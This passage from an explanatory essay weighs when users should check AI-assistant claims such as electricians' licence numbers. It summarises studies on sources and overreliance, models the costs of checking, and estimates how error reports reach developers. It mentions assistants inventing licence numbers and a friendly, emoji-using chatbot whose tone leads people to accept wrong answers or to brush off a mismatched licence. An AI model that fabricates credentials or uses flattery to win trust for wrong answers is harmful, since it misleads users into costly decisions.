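| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Sources moved people in the right direction in every row of the table. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether or not it was correct. This is a good reason to give users a firm's licence number instead of a paragraph on why the firm is excellent.

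The improvement came even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. Those who did click took about twice as long (2.1 minutes against 1.1). When Theta was wrong, people reached the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't. Careful people may both click more and reason better, so clicking may explain only part of the difference. People who clicked still got these questions wrong 63% of the time, even though every source in the experiment was real and relevant. The results would presumably have been worse with invented or irrelevant sources.

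Twenty-nine participants, fewer than one in ten, also wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it came without sources, and one called the absence of links a red flag. They reasoned much like the careful buyer in Grossman's model, who assumes the worst about a seller who stays silent.

In a study by Yazan and colleagues, participants answered six multiple-choice questions with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They could open a web search with a button or use any other website or AI tool. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. They were no more likely to visit these pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Checking therefore looks more like a habit than a response to a suspicious answer. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit ordinary pages.

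People checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this led them to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. On balance, it slightly lowered their accuracy.

Visiting more web pages didn't make people more accurate either, though those who tended to consult other AI tools did do better. The finding about web pages may not apply to checkable advice, because the team chose questions that were unusually hard to settle by searching. Sources conflict on them, as they do on the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. A licence number leads to one official record, so the homeowner doesn't have to choose between conflicting websites.

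The participants were also unusual, because most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install a tracking extension. Those who stayed had a search button in front of them throughout, and they probably checked far more than they would at home.

The experiment also compared a neutral chatbot with one that used emojis and friendly phrases such as "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the friendly version more often, although the effect on their accuracy was too small to detect. They didn't check the friendly version any less, so its tone seems to have mattered afterwards, when they chose between its answer and what they had found. A friendly assistant might therefore find it easier to reassure a homeowner who notices that the name on a licence doesn't quite match.

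### When a check is worth the trouble

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so skipping a check isn't always due to laziness. If so, easier checks should make people less likely to accept wrong AI output (overreliance).

In five studies with 731 people, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI's accuracy was usually about 80%. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

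The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares wide) but made no detectable difference in small ones, which people could easily solve by themselves. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") didn't help, because following it was nearly as tiring as solving the maze. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. That group was very small, but the result suggests people will reject bad advice when the error is obvious. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

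An assistant could make a mismatched licence just as obvious by showing the board's record beside its own claim, with any difference in another colour. The homeowner would then see in seconds instead of minutes that the licence belongs to somebody else.

The same reasoning gives a simple rule. A check pays when:

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss if the error goes unnoticed > cost of checking

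Suppose a user values their time at $24 an hour, or 40 cents a minute. With invented figures for the rest, four checks might compare like this:

| Check | Chance of an error | Chance of catching it | Loss | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician's licence, all five questions | 2% | 90% | $2,000 | $36 | $2.00 (5 minutes) |
| Electrician's licence, only whether the number exists | 2% | 30% | $2,000 | $12 | $0.40 (1 minute) |
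| Savings firm's reference number | 0.5% | 80% | $10,000 | $40 | $1.20 (3 minutes) |
| Charger's UL file number | 5% | 60% | $25 | $0.75 | $3.20 (8 minutes) |

The full licence check is well worth doing. It takes four minutes longer than confirming that the number exists, time worth $1.60, and saves another $24 on average. Checking the charger isn't worthwhile if the buyer could lose only its price, mostly because opening an account with UL takes so long. But if one falsely certified charger in 500 caused a $50,000 fire, the average loss from such a charger would rise to $125 and the expected saving from checking to $3.75, so the check would be barely worthwhile.

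Checking is also harder for some users than for others. Oyemike and colleagues point out that a check uses mobile data and needs a working connection. In their survey, people who complained of slow loading or a weak signal were less likely to verify answers (80.7% against 87.2%), although that difference could be due to chance.

The chance of an error is the hardest number for users to estimate. They seem to rely on their trust in the assistant instead, which would explain why people who trusted chatbots checked less in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Checking also becomes less worthwhile as assistants improve. If only one licence claim in 1,000 were false, the full check would save $1.80 on average and cost $2, so a sensible homeowner would stop doing it. But an assistant that made a million such recommendations would mislead 1,000 people, and hardly anyone would be looking for the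 errors.

### How a few checkers might protect everyone

The rule includes only the benefit to the person who checks. Other people also benefit if that person reports the error and the developer fixes it.

Suppose an assistant gives out 10,000 answers containing invented licence numbers, and 1% of the recipients look them up, catching about 100. If one in ten of them reports the error, the developer receives about ten reports. That could be plenty if the developer traces them to a common cause, such as a model that writes licence numbers from memory, but correcting only the reported numbers would help almost nobody.

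How soon the developer learns of bad answers depends on reporting as much as on checking. If 1% of users check and a tenth of those report a mismatch, the developer gets one report for every 1,000 bad answers. About 1,000 people will have received a bad answer by the time it acts if it responds to the first report, or about 5,000 if it waits for five. If there were a "report a mismatch" button beside the licence number, half of the checkers might report, and the first report would then come after about 200 bad answers.

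Rare errors can go unreported. If the assistant lists the wrong licence for one small-town electrician and recommends that firm to 200 people, each with a 0.1% chance of reporting the error, the probability that nobody reports it is 0.999^200, or about 82%.

These calculations also wrongly assume that checkers are a random sample of users. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, men, liberals and people in cities were more likely to check citations. If city dwellers do most of the checking, an assistant's errors about rural electricians could last much longer than its errors about urban ones. The people who check most may also trust assistants least, and so seldom ask them for an electrician.

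A false number can mislead people who don't check it. Suppose 60% of users would hire an unlicensed firm that an assistant recommended without a number. Suppose also that a false licence number raises this to 65% among users who don't look it up, but lowers it to 10% among those who do. The false number then reduces bad hires overall only if more than about 9% of users check it. If only 1% check, users would be better off with no number. A genuine number doesn't carry this risk, so developers who expect little checking have more reason to confirm numbers before showing them.

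Occasional checks can deter dishonest sellers too, but the penalty has to be large. In the simulated market with $8 deposits, a seller gained $2 by cheating. If buyers challenged only 1% of false claims, the deposit would have to exceed $200 to deter cheating. Few small electricians would want to deposit such a large multiple of their profit on every job.

A regulator or consumer group could pay people to check instead of relying on volunteers. If 1% of an assistant's licence numbers were false, looking up 300 randomly chosen recommendations would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false number. At five minutes each, the lookups would take 25 hours. The sample would include rural electricians in proportion to how often the assistant recommends them.
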